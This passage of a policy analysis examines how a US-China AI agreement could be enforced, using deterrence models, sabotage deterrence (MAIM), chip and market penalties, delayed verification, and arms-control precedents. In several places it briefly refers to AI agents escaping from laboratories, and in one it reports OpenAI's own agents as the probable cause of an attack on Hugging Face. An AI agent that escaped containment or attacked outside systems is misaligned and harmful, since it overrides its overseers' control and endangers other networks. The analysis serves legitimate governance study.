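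They also use a simple model to argue that an agreement could last even between suspicious rivals. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a government values today's balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −1. If it breaks the agreement first, it has a 75% chance of winning, provided that no catastrophe happens. With r as the chance of a catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth:

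(1 − r) × 0.75 × 1.5 − r = 1.125 − 2.125r

This is less than 1 if r is above about 6%, so a government that sees a greater risk than that should keep the agreement. Aarne and Petrie similarly find that a perceived risk of 10% could be enough if neither side values victory much more than the present balance. But if the government values victory at 3 instead of 1.5, the required risk rises to 38%. The agreement would then depend on leaders being very frightened of AI, or on the rules reducing the gain from moving first.

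### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project to build an AI powerful enough to dominate it. If every government expected this, none would have much reason to try building one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already exists to some extent because AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt.

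The threatened government would decide alone when to act. It might begin by spying, then recruit an insider to damage a model or have hackers quietly spoil its training. If that failed, it could attack a data centre's cooling or electricity supply more openly, and bombing would be a last resort. A cyberattack can be quick if hackers are already inside the network, but using that access usually reveals it. The rival can also retaliate by attacking data centres in the country that acted.

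Critics object that the red line is unclear because AI improves gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single, unmistakable event, and because the same model may serve business and war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that governments can tell each other which projects they consider destabilising and leave ordinary uses alone. They are particularly worried about systems that take over AI research and quickly improve their successors. Focusing on these systems narrows the problem but does not remove it. Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies already claim that AI writes a substantial part of their code, so there may be no obvious day when AI takes over the research.

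Another objection is that a government may notice a rival's progress too late to deter it. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not a new training method. MAIM's three proposers expect spies to provide much of the missing information, since AI companies have many employees and weak security. They also suggest inspections by AI systems that would report a violation without revealing other secrets. If governments rely on spies, however, better security protects a model from thieves and terrorists but also makes it harder for a rival to see that the project is harmless. Inspections would avoid this problem, but they need the sort of agreement that MAIM is supposed to do without.

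Escalation may be the hardest problem. Training runs and cooling systems fail for ordinary reasons, and a frightened government might blame its rival. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI needed several days to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. Under the proposal, governments would explain in advance how they would escalate, prefer cyberattacks to bombs, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But leaders might be more willing to order an attack if they expected fewer deaths.

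Sabotage can also work technically and still fail to stop a program. Stuxnet destroyed many Iranian centrifuges by 2010, yet Iran was enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. An AI developer that has kept copies of its model and methods can start again on other chips. The attack may delay the developer by only a few months, and it gives the developer a reason to hide its next project better.

MAIM is best understood as describing what governments might do if an agreement failed or they never reached one. It offers no suitable response to a late declaration or a small excess of compute. The MIRI draft would make sabotage easier by concentrating chips at known sites, where other states could disable them. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage, but a government that fears a surprise attack may see it as a reason to refuse the agreement.

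### Chips, markets and safety information as penalties

Governments could withhold something that the other side wants, which is a stronger response than a complaint but weaker than an attack. Washington can decide by itself to stop exports of AI chips, and new deliveries could end within days, though American chip companies would lose sales. A ban can make the next forbidden run more expensive, but it cannot stop one in progress, because the chips already in China would continue to work and the run in the earlier example needs only about 2.6% of them.

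The threat also depends on China receiving chips while it complies. In the repeated game at the start, a further punishment worth 1 a year reduced the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 11% to 7%. If China is denied the chips anyway, withholding them adds no punishment, so the figure returns to 11%. The United States has little left to withhold, because the November 2026 rules add to the earlier export controls and there are few Chinese orders for the chips still on offer.

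Controls already in force could become useful again if Washington offered to relax them. It might, for example, release a fixed number of chips for each year that inspectors confirmed China had kept the agreement, and withhold the next year's chips after a breach. The chips could carry reporting devices and go only to declared sites, so that they didn't help a secret project. Sheehan's warning against trading safety measures for looser controls is a serious objection, because China might then follow the rules only while the deliveries lasted. The offer would also lose value as Chinese factories improved.

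An agreement also needs penalties that China can use against the United States. China's strongest economic lever is probably its control of rare-earth minerals, since it refines most of the world's supply. If Beijing restricted exports after an American breach, it would lose sales and encourage other countries to build their own refineries.

Either government could close its market to the offender's AI products or other goods, and could increase the restrictions gradually. The restrictions would also impose costs on companies and consumers at home, who would press for exemptions. Tariffs would also deter little if the other government expected them whether or not it complied, as in the dispute over cyber theft. An agreement could reduce this problem by specifying in advance which restrictions would follow a breach and what would end them.

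Withholding safety information is quick and costs almost no money, but it can make the shared danger worse. If Chinese engineers no longer learn how American laboratories test whether an AI agent can escape, an escape from a Chinese laboratory becomes more likely, and it may harm American networks. A government could reasonably suspend joint research or expert visits, but it should keep sending incident warnings during a dispute, when each side is most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

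### Enforcement inside China

Even if China signed a treaty in good faith, its regulators might lack the independence to enforce it. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on independent national regulators who could halt training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. Chinese regulators answer to a political leadership that may value a successful AI company more than strict compliance. The regulators might overlook a small breach at first and later find that they had allowed a much larger one.

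Local officials may also protect an important company from inspectors sent by Beijing, because they gain from investment and growth. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. Results improved after the central government sent its own inspection teams.

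That experience also suggests that a treaty can ask for competent regulators and outside checks, even if it can't make the regulators independent. China's civil nuclear industry works roughly this way. Its national regulators belong to a system led by the Communist Party, but the IAEA also inspects some sites. The comparison is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would need access to every large group of chips.

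The MIRI draft depends less on Chinese regulators than *A Narrow Path* does, at least for chips and training. American inspectors would be present at Chinese data centres and could refuse to approve a training run. The research restrictions are more vulnerable, since each country's own agency would have to punish its scientists. Central inspectors could help against a disobedient province or company, but not if the leadership in Beijing had ordered the breach. In that case, only foreign inspectors, informants or intelligence agencies would be likely to reveal it.

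Washington has a similar problem, because its testing centre has no power over the companies. The draft makes each government responsible for everyone in its jurisdiction. A run by a private laboratory in California or a provincial company in China would be a breach even if the national government did not know about it. This closes the gap left by the word "knowingly" in the 2015 cyber agreement.

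It would be unwise, however, to punish a government as severely for failing to detect a company's project as for running a secret programme of its own. The draft already requires a government that discovers a forbidden run to halt it and report it to the technical body. Washington and Beijing could agree on lighter penalties for a government that does this promptly and heavier ones for one that hides the run. Otherwise an honest regulator who found a violation would have a reason to keep quiet.

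## When a shared threat justifies postponing scrutiny

A shared threat can justify postponing scrutiny of what a partner did before an agreement, or of what it does on subjects the agreement does not cover. It seldom justifies ignoring signs that the partner is breaking the agreement itself. In either case, the delay has to be short enough that the partner would not benefit from cheating during it, which for AI probably means months rather than years.

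### What the delays bought

| Conduct set aside | Case | What the delay helped to secure | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | North Korea, 1994 | An eight-year freeze at Yongbyon | No account of earlier plutonium |
| Past | Iran, 2015 | Three and a half years within the main nuclear limits | Poor records for later inspectors |
| Suspected breach | Soviet biological weapons, 1989–1992 | Visits to laboratories, and arms treaties without a public quarrel | Weapons research continued |
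| Suspected breach | Russia's 9M729 missile, 2011–2014 | Nothing clear | Russia had almost finished testing |
| Suspected breach | Pakistan, 1981–1990 | A supply route to the Afghan rebels | Pakistan developed a bomb |
| Outside the pact | Katyn, from 1943 | No open quarrel with Stalin during the war | Pressure on the Poles to drop their inquiry |
| Outside the pact | Xinjiang, from 2021 | Climate talks | Little, because Congress acted separately |

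Pakistan's enrichment counts as a suspected breach because its ruler had promised President Reagan to stay below 5%.

Negotiators with North Korea and Iran accepted not knowing about past nuclear work in return for limits on material that could soon have become bombs. This caused problems later, when inspectors had no reliable starting point. For governments that overlooked a present breach, the harm came sooner, because the partner continued the conduct that worried them. When the conduct fell outside the pact, much depended on whether anyone else was free to act. The US Congress could ban goods from Xinjiang, whereas Britain pressed the Polish government in exile in London to stop asking about Katyn.

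Seven cases cannot prove that the kind of deferral caused these differences. Governments tend to overlook a breach when they badly need the partner or have no good way to penalize it. Those that did so here might have done poorly even if they had objected at once.

### The case for waiting

When a danger is immediate, quarrelling over an unrelated offence may do more harm than the offence itself. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that threats on that scale can bring even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. A government that insists on settling old complaints first could miss the chance to cooperate. Churchill had this excuse in April 1943. But urgency justifies a delay only while it lasts, and both the silence about Katyn and the American certifications of Pakistan continued after the emergencies that had excused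 them were over.

Starting without a full account can also give inspectors access they would otherwise be denied. North Korea would probably have refused again if the United States had demanded complete disclosure in 1994. By postponing that demand, the United States got eight years of monitoring at Yongbyon. However, the monitoring covered only the frozen plants, so it did not settle the postponed question or reveal enrichment elsewhere. An early count of declared AI chips would similarly give inspectors some access, but it would not settle postponed questions or reveal undeclared chips.

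A third argument is that no single dispute should block progress on other issues. The climate talks support this, since Washington accused Beijing of genocide and still reached two joint statements with it on emissions. The Krasnoyarsk radar is a counterexample, because the United States let that one violation hold up new nuclear agreements, and about a year later Gorbachev promised to remove the radar. Holding up agreements suited that case because the dispute was on the same subject and the Soviet Union badly wanted the agreements, but Beijing has shown no comparable eagerness for an AI treaty.

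### The case against waiting

Records disappear even when nobody is hiding anything. VCDNP's seminar summary *Deferred Verification* (2019) lists lost and incomplete files among the main obstacles to checking how much nuclear material a state has produced. A dishonest state can also remove evidence deliberately, as Soviet officials did when they cleaned up their laboratories in the months before the first Western visits. Some evidence lasts longer, such as the uranium particles that inspectors found in Iran more than a decade after the programme ended. AI is closer to the Soviet case, because a training run leaves no similar physical residue. Once an operator has deleted the logs and moved the model, an inspector who examines the chips may find no trace of the run.

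Postponing scrutiny also gives a state that is cheating time to finish. Russia had almost finished testing its missile by the time the United States publicly accused it of breaking the INF Treaty. An earlier accusation might also have failed, because Russia already wanted to leave the treaty, but Russia would have had less to give up.

A government that postpones scrutiny may also come to depend on the partner or on the negotiations. Britain, France and Germany put off snapback, the return of UN sanctions on Iran, to keep negotiations going, and used it only when their power to do so was about to expire. Pakistan fits the argument only in part, because the war in Afghanistan created the American dependence, and the aid ended when the war did.

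Governments struggle most to answer the objection that other people suffer the consequences of postponing scrutiny. Polish families lived with a false account of the Katyn murders, and India faced a nuclear-armed neighbour. Churchill could decide which risks Britain should take for the alliance, but he had a much weaker claim to decide that the Poles should stop asking who had killed their officers.

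### How long an audit can wait

The repeated game introduced at the beginning can show how delay weakens deterrence. Each year, a state gains 2 more by cheating than by complying, and loses 2 if the pact has collapsed. It values a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff this year. Suppose that nobody checks for k years, and then a single audit catches the cheat with probability Q. If the cheat is caught, the pact ends for good.

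Over k years the cheat gains 2 × (1 − 0.9^k)/0.1. The later loss of the pact is worth 0.9^k × 2/0.1, and the cheat suffers it with probability Q. The 0.1 cancels, so the audit deters cheating when:

0.9^k × Q × 2 ≥ 2 × (1 − 0.9^k)

The table gives the lowest Q that satisfies this, along with two variations. In the first, lost evidence cuts the audit's chance of success by a fifth each year, and the figure is the chance the same audit would need if the evidence were fresh. In the second, the evidence survives, and ordinary monitoring also has a 5% chance of catching the cheat in each year of the delay.

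| Delay | Evidence survives | A fifth is lost each year | Monitoring adds 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| 2 years | 23% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 years | 37% | 73% | 23% |
| 5 years | 69% | Impossible | 45% |
| 7 years | Impossible | Impossible | 76% |

If scrutiny is postponed for seven years, even certain detection at the end does not deter cheating, because the cheat has already gained more than it can lose. If no evidence survives, Q is zero and any delay invites cheating. Monitoring that has a 5% chance of detecting cheating during the delay would not deter anybody by itself, but it makes a seven-year delay workable if the final audit is good.

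Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, prove more generally that cooperation can survive late information if the delay has a fixed maximum and the players are patient enough. They divide the game into separate strands, so that by the time a strand resumes, everyone has seen what happened in its last round. Each strand then works like a game without delay but with a lower discount factor. In the example here, a five-year wait lowers the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.59. If the governments were more patient, with an annual discount factor of 0.98, a seven-year delay would need an audit with only a 15% chance of success. The proof fails if information can arrive arbitrarily late, and cooperation then requires further assumptions about how good the information is or how the players communicate.

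Studies of simpler settings also found that punishment works less well when it is delayed. In the simulations of *Time-dependent effects hinder cooperation on the public goods game* (2022), fines became less effective the later offenders paid them. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) reviews work by Friedman and colleagues, who found that players cooperated more when they could retaliate sooner. Neither study measured how governments behave.

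### Why a shared threat can weaken the penalty

A frightening enough shared threat makes the collapse of a pact worse for everyone, which can both strengthen and weaken deterrence. Suppose an unrestricted AI race is worth −1 a year to each side instead of 1. A state caught cheating then loses 4 a year instead of 2, so the audit needed after five years falls from 69% to 35%. But the state that ends the pact also loses 4 a year, so it has a stronger reason to forgive the cheating. If the cheat expects to be forgiven half the time, the audit needed rises back to 69%.

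Economists call a threat "renegotiation-proof" if the parties would still carry it out when they could agree to drop it. According to Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, players who can talk after a breach are unlikely to carry out a punishment that hurts them both, since either could propose to forget the breach and go on cooperating. They show that a credible punishment has to leave the injured side at least as well off as before, and the offender worse off than under cooperation even if it resists.

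The example meets this condition if a caught state must keep to the limit for one more year while its rival is free to exceed it. The rival earns 5 that year and the offender earns, say, 0. Both then return to earning 3 a year. A state deciding whether to cheat therefore weighs a gain of 2 against a later loss that it values at 2.7. Once caught, it also prefers to accept the penalty, because accepting is worth 27 in total, while resisting for a year and then accepting is worth 25.3. The rival benefits from the penalty, so it has no reason to waive it.

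A smaller penalty deters only if cheating is more likely to be caught. One year of this penalty requires at least a 74% chance of detection, while five years requires 18%. The penalty must also be larger when scrutiny is delayed for longer, because a state can gain more by cheating before it is caught. Two years of undetected cheating bring in 3.8, and a one-year penalty at the end takes back only 2.43, so it would not deter even if detection were certain.

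If one side breaks the agreement, letting the injured side train a larger model would increase the danger to both. A better penalty would benefit the injured side without increasing that danger, for example by making the offender hand over some of its chips or admit extra inspectors.

The temptation to forgive grows with the number of parties and with the value of cooperation. In Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), a punishment works only if the countries imposing it would not do better together by overlooking the breach. Suppose that restraint takes 3 points from a country and gives every country, including itself, 2 points. With two countries, the injured one gets 2 points while the offender makes amends by restraining itself alone, but only 1 if both resume cooperation, so it punishes. With three, the two injured countries get 2 points each by punishing the offender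 and 3 each by forgiving it, so they forgive. Barrett finds that nearly all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it. An AI pact between Washington and Beijing has the advantage of needing only two parties.

The form of the threat also matters. *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* contrasts two defence games. When protection depends on everyone's combined effort, each player is tempted to leave the work to others. When it depends on the smallest effort, because an enemy will attack the weakest point, players have a reason to do their share as long as the others do. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews a group of models that reach a similar conclusion, in which a threat makes each player's contribution more critical. In an experiment reported in *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation*, 105 people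 in groups of three decided how much to give to a common fund, and they free-rode less under threat of electric shocks.

The risk of AI agents escaping seems to depend on the least careful laboratory, since one careless laboratory can endanger both countries. A state gains little by secretly neglecting its own containment, so its rival can wait to check whether it has kept a promise to contain its agents. Waiting to check a limit on training is much riskier, because a state that breaks the limit may get ahead.

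### A year of delay in AI

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. A forum post, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, gives the doubling time since 2023 as 131 days, a little over four months. If task length doubled every four months, it would double three times during a one-year delay. The best models could then go from one-day tasks when a pact began to eight-day tasks by the time of the audit.

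That rate is uncertain. For one leading model, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the upper bound at 2.3 times the central estimate. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and the trend changes somewhat with the choice of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that new models may not be measured for some time, or at all. The commentary *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. But even at METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months, task length would more than triple in a year. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, however.

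Fast progress makes cheating harder to deter because a model trained in secret may give its owner a lead that survives the pact. If the lead makes collapse worth 2 a year to the cheat instead of 1, the required audit doubles to 22% for a one-year delay and 74% for a three-year delay. With a four-year delay, no audit is good enough. Governments might also count time in doublings if they think each one could overturn the balance between them. If they discount by 0.9 every four months, a one-year delay needs a 37% audit and a two-year delay needs 88%. Deterrence fails if the delay is much longer than that.

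A breach can also take much less than a year. The forbidden run in the earlier chip example took 100 days, so a state could finish three such runs before an annual audit.

### Tests for a defensible delay

A defensible delay in scrutiny has a fixed end date, preserves records, continues monitoring and does not waive later judgement. None of the cases meets all four conditions. The 1994 agreement with North Korea came closest, because inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, kept the spent fuel under seal and were still owed a full account of the country's past nuclear activity.

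The North Korean deal tied inspection to a construction project rather than a date. An AI pact could instead set a day for inspectors to examine a postponed question, whether or not other parts of the agreement are on schedule. States should also not benefit from stalling. Baker and colleagues suggest that a pact could treat refusal to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself, so the accuser would not have to prove what a closed building contains.

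Records are harder to protect, because a state may fear that a full declaration will serve as a target list. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a way for North Korea to commit to a full declaration without revealing it all at once. The paper divides a map of the country into 151,200 points about a mile apart. For each point, North Korea would record whether it had a site there and convert the entry into a hash. It would combine the hashes in pairs, repeatedly, until one short code remained, and initially hand over only that code. It could later reveal one entry at a time, using the intermediate hashes to prove that the entry was in the original declaration without exposing the others. If American intelligence suspected an undeclared site, North Korea would have to show whether the declaration included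 it. If the declaration omitted the site, a special inspection would follow.

Washington and Beijing could exchange codes of this kind for their lists of chips and data centres. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) extends the idea by linking successive records of each warhead, which would also suit chips that owners move or resell. It combines American and Russian hashing standards, so neither side has to trust the other's. But a code can show only that a declaration has not changed, not that it was true, and it cannot stop anyone from destroying evidence the declaration left out. Audit trails could record what the chips have been doing. Scher and Thiergart note that these are a standard software tool, though it is unclear how secure rival states could make them.

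Monitoring has to continue because the audit may be years away. In *Deferred Verification*, Podvig and Rodgers (2017) propose a system for nuclear material that leaves the most secret part unchecked for years. A state declares its total stock and puts the material in its weapons into a closed segment. Inspectors check everything outside that segment, and the state may not add material to the segment. As the state dismantles weapons, their material comes out in a form that inspectors can measure and compare with the original declaration.

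The same approach could cover military AI chips, but unlike plutonium in a closed store, chips in a closed building can go on training models. The closed group would therefore have to be too small to complete a forbidden run before the audit. On the earlier assumptions, about 7,900 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a one-year deferral would require fewer chips than that, and a two-year deferral would require fewer than about half as many.

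Finally, a postponed question must stay open. After the IAEA's board closed the file on Iran's weapons research, inspectors could still ask about undeclared uranium, and doing so brought much of the past back under scrutiny. The 2015 cyber agreement likewise left the United States free to prosecute earlier thefts.

By these standards, Washington and Beijing could reasonably agree not to punish each other's past chip smuggling, as long as the smuggled chips are included in the first count. They could also leave Xinjiang and Taiwan out of the AI talks while other officials, legislators and courts remain free to deal with those issues. If a data centre looked suspicious, it would be sensible to take a few days to check the evidence, but if the two governments waited for the next summit, a training run there might be over.

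## When accountability must be written into the agreement

A government that finds a suspicious data centre can act within days only if it already knows whom to ask, how soon an answer is due and what it may do if the answer is unsatisfactory. Some agreements between rival states have settled these questions in much more detail than others.

### The enforcement terms compared

| Pact | Information owed | Judge of a breach | Penalty in the text | Who could block a judgement | Result |
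|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | None; satellites did the monitoring | Each government, after complaints to a joint commission | None, apart from withdrawal | Either side, in the commission | Moscow removed its illegal radar after years of dispute |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Answers in consultations; declarations came later | UN Security Council could investigate | None | Any permanent member | Soviet programme ran until at least 1992 |
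| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missile data; inspections until 2001 | Each government, after complaints to a joint commission | None, apart from withdrawal | Either side, in the commission | Destruction of 2,692 missiles; Russia later deployed a banned one |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Access to frozen plants; full account later | IAEA, for the full account | Loss of key reactor parts | North Korea, by refusing inspectors | Eight-year freeze, no full account |
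| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Declarations and IAEA inspections | Any party could complain; Security Council voted | Return of UN sanctions | Nobody, by veto | Three and a half years within the main limits; disputed sanctions since 2025 |
| US-China cyber agreement, 2015 | Answers to requests for help | Nobody | None | No procedure to block | Fewer intrusions, then an American accusation |

Snapback had the clearest effect of any term in the table. It let UN sanctions on Iran return in 2025 without Russia or China being able to veto them, though it could not make either country apply them.

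The inspection terms of the INF Treaty also mattered, but in a more limited way. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy its missiles because of Gorbachev's politics, and the inspections let Washington be sure that it had done so. At Yongbyon, inspectors and seals ensured that the world would know if North Korea touched the stored fuel, and North Korea left the fuel alone until it abandoned the deal.

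Politics explains other results better. Chinese intrusions began to fall more than a year before the cyber agreement. Moscow admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation when Gorbachev wanted the next arms treaty. The Iran deal began to fail when a new American president withdrew from it. Its strongest penalty was aimed only at Iran, which responded to the withdrawal mainly by exceeding the deal's limits.

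The Soviet leadership approved the expansion of its biological weapons programme before it signed the convention, and it helped to remove on-site checks from the British draft. The convention's lack of inspections therefore does not fully explain the programme. A government that planned to cheat would probably have refused a stricter treaty. Comparing strong treaties with weak ones can mislead, because governments choose terms that suit their existing plans.

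### Do states comply because they fear punishment?

Most diplomats assume that states intend to keep their treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, defend that assumption but accept that statistics can't prove it. They ask how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think deliberate violations are rare, and that most apparent breaches come from ambiguous wording, a government's inability to do what it promised, or the time that large changes take.

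The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was ambiguous about where early-warning radars could stand. It required them to be on the "periphery" of a country, and before Krasnoyarsk the Soviet Union had built radars as much as 400 kilometres from its border, where their legality was debatable. Governments are often unable to keep promises that concern private conduct. A government that promises to cut sulphur pollution has to change how power stations and drivers behave. Even American and West German export controls failed to stop companies from supplying Iraq's nuclear weapons programme.

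Chayes and Chayes would manage such problems with clearer rules, practical help and continued argument. They consider sanctions expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use. They also don't expect perfect compliance. Police on American motorways tolerate an average speed perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and treaty members similarly tolerate some breaches as long as the main bargain survives. The United States pressed the Soviet Union about the Krasnoyarsk radar for years without ever seriously trying to leave the treaty. Tolerance may be risky, though, since some observers thought that American silence about earlier radars had encouraged the Soviet Union to build this one 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

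Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, object that high compliance may only mean that states promise little. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after a 75% cut in rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have chosen easier music. States can likewise choose treaties that require little change, so Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth, the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

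In the model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other responds by raising its own tariffs for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% reduction. As the agreed reduction grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment must last longer. Even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a reduction of more than about 37%.

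Several arms agreements fit this argument. The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%, roughly the increase both sides were planning. The naval limits of the 1920s were stricter, and states cheated on them. Foreign observers could count the large ships in a dockyard but could not weigh them, and the United States missed most of the Japanese violations. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20% larger than announced.

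The INF Treaty is harder to fit with this argument, because it was deep but set no penalty for cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that the treaty may have been shallower than it looks, because the Soviet system from which it departed no longer exists. That reply applies better to the cuts of the 1990s than to a treaty signed four years before the Soviet Union ended. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement has.

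Both camps claim the rules on oil tankers as a success. For more than two decades, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to 30 times the legal amount. A convention negotiated in 1978 instead required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Port inspectors could see whether a ship had them, and a ship without the right certificate could be detained at a cost of about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Because the new rule was both easier to check and backed by a heavier penalty, it is impossible to tell from this case which change mattered more.

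The disagreement is narrower for particular AI promises. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is shallow, so clear wording and regular talks should be enough. A compute limit would stop each government from building models it wants, and Downs and colleagues expect that type of promise to fail without a penalty.

### What a review of 82 studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to settle the matter with methods from medical research. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured what a treaty had achieved. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

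Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and the sea had no measurable benefit on average. In those fields, an enforcement mechanism was the only design feature associated with better results. Poirier defines this as a specific sanction that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, gives fines and expulsion as examples and reports no similar benefit from complaint procedures, oversight or transparency.

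This gives Downs and colleagues some support, particularly since transparency is one of the remedies the other school prefers. But trade treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. The effects were also larger when researchers measured them from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier suspects that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave, which is close to what Chayes and Chayes believe.

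The review is weak evidence about a pact between the United States and China because it excluded treaties with only two parties. Treaties from smaller negotiations did better, which is encouraging, but even those involved several countries. Governments also choose which treaties include sanctions, and they may include them in treaties they already intend to keep, so the review has the same selection problem as simple compliance rates.

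Another difficulty is that the researchers combined the studies by converting each result to a z-statistic, which divides the estimated effect by its uncertainty. A small effect in a very large study can then score as highly as a large effect in a small one. The lack of a measurable benefit also does not prove that a treaty failed. Poirier and Hoffman accept that many treaties outside trade may not have been studied rigorously enough.

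They nevertheless conclude that new treaties outside trade are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms. That conclusion is too strong for arms control. The INF Treaty had no such mechanism by Poirier's definition, yet the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Monitoring is also still useful despite the finding on transparency, because a court or committee cannot fairly punish a breach without evidence of it.

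### The case for leaving penalties out

Two presidents can reach a spoken understanding in an afternoon, but a formal arms treaty takes far longer. Chayes and Chayes list six American bodies that normally help to prepare a position for arms talks, from the State Department to the CIA, and the Senate must then consent to the treaty. Amending it can require the same process again, which is a serious drawback because AI changes so quickly.

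Leaders can also keep an informal promise secret. In 1962 President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by privately promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. He would have found it much harder to make that promise in a public text with a penalty for breaking it. Similarly, a government might admit in private that an AI agent had escaped from one of its laboratories, but refuse to sign a document that made the admission proof of a breach.

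Strict terms may also prevent a deal. A government that doubts its ability to comply, or expects an unfair judge, will ask for vaguer wording or refuse to join. Governments sometimes strengthen vague agreements later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required no reductions in harmful chemicals. Two years later its members agreed to halve their use of the main ones, and by 1990 they had agreed to end it. But scientists had become more certain of the damage in the meantime, and new evidence about AI may not convince both governments in the same way.

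States can write down a penalty without creating a court. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, China suspended new controls on rare-earth exports. The United States held back higher tariffs and a new export rule until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. Each government could restore what it had suspended if the other broke the agreement. This works for tariffs and export licences because both sides can see and reverse them, but it would work less well for a secret training run.

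### When an unwritten promise is too weak

When a promise is unwritten, the injured side has to notice a breach, persuade others that it happened and punish the offender later. That may be enough if both sides wanted the promised conduct anyway. If the promise requires them to act very differently than they otherwise would, six circumstances make a written text necessary.

**Cheating brings quick gains.** The forbidden training run in the earlier example took 100 days. If the two governments wait to discuss procedure until one of them suspects a run, the run may end before they agree. They need to set deadlines for answers and inspections before any dispute arises.

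**The harm is hard to reverse.** Unlike a tariff, a rival's knowledge of how to build a model cannot be removed. Later retaliation does not undo the damage, so the agreement should let the injured side demand an immediate halt while the facts are still in dispute.

Evidence disappears, so the duty to keep records has to begin when the pact does. The text should also treat a missing record as a breach in itself, because otherwise an offender's best defence would be to destroy the evidence.

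**The accused could veto the judgement.** World trade rules offer a remedy. Under the old system, either party could block a panel's report, and members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization reversed the rule in 1995, so a report now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. But the United States later blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body. By December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear new appeals, so a losing government could stall a case by appealing. Russia and China used a similar method against the panel of experts on Iran. An agreement therefore needs a way to fill judges' seats when one party refuses to cooperate.

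**Private companies carry out the regulated activity.** A government may honestly not know what a laboratory is doing. The agreement should oblige it to find out, for example by requiring companies to report large training runs and serious incidents, and should state that the government is accountable for what the companies do.

**Governments will change.** In the repeated game, a state complied if the other side had at least an 11% chance a year of catching it. Suppose there is also a one in four chance each year that a new government drops the pact for its own reasons. The discount factor of 0.9 then falls to 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, and the required chance of detection rises to:

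(1 − 0.675) / 0.675 ≈ 48%

The payoffs cancel out because a state gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 a year if the agreement collapses. If a written agreement reduced the yearly risk of abandonment to 5%, the figure would fall to 17%. Writing an agreement down may not reduce the risk much, because the 159-page Iran deal did not stop a new president from leaving. But the spoken and informal arrangements were even weaker, since the Geneva talks on AI ended with the administration that began them.

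A limit on compute meets all six conditions, so a spoken version would be nearly worthless. The incident channel can begin with less in writing, because a government that warns its rival of an escaping agent often protects itself too, but Washington still needs a written requirement that American companies report incidents. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI falls between the two. An army might gain from removing human approval in the first hours of a war, the harm could be permanent, the evidence would be mostly software and orders, and the leaders who made the promise will leave office.

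### The Shenzhen pledge as a clause

The draft below starts from Treasury Secretary Bessent's clearest version of the understanding, reported by The Straits Times, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The numbers in the draft are illustrative.

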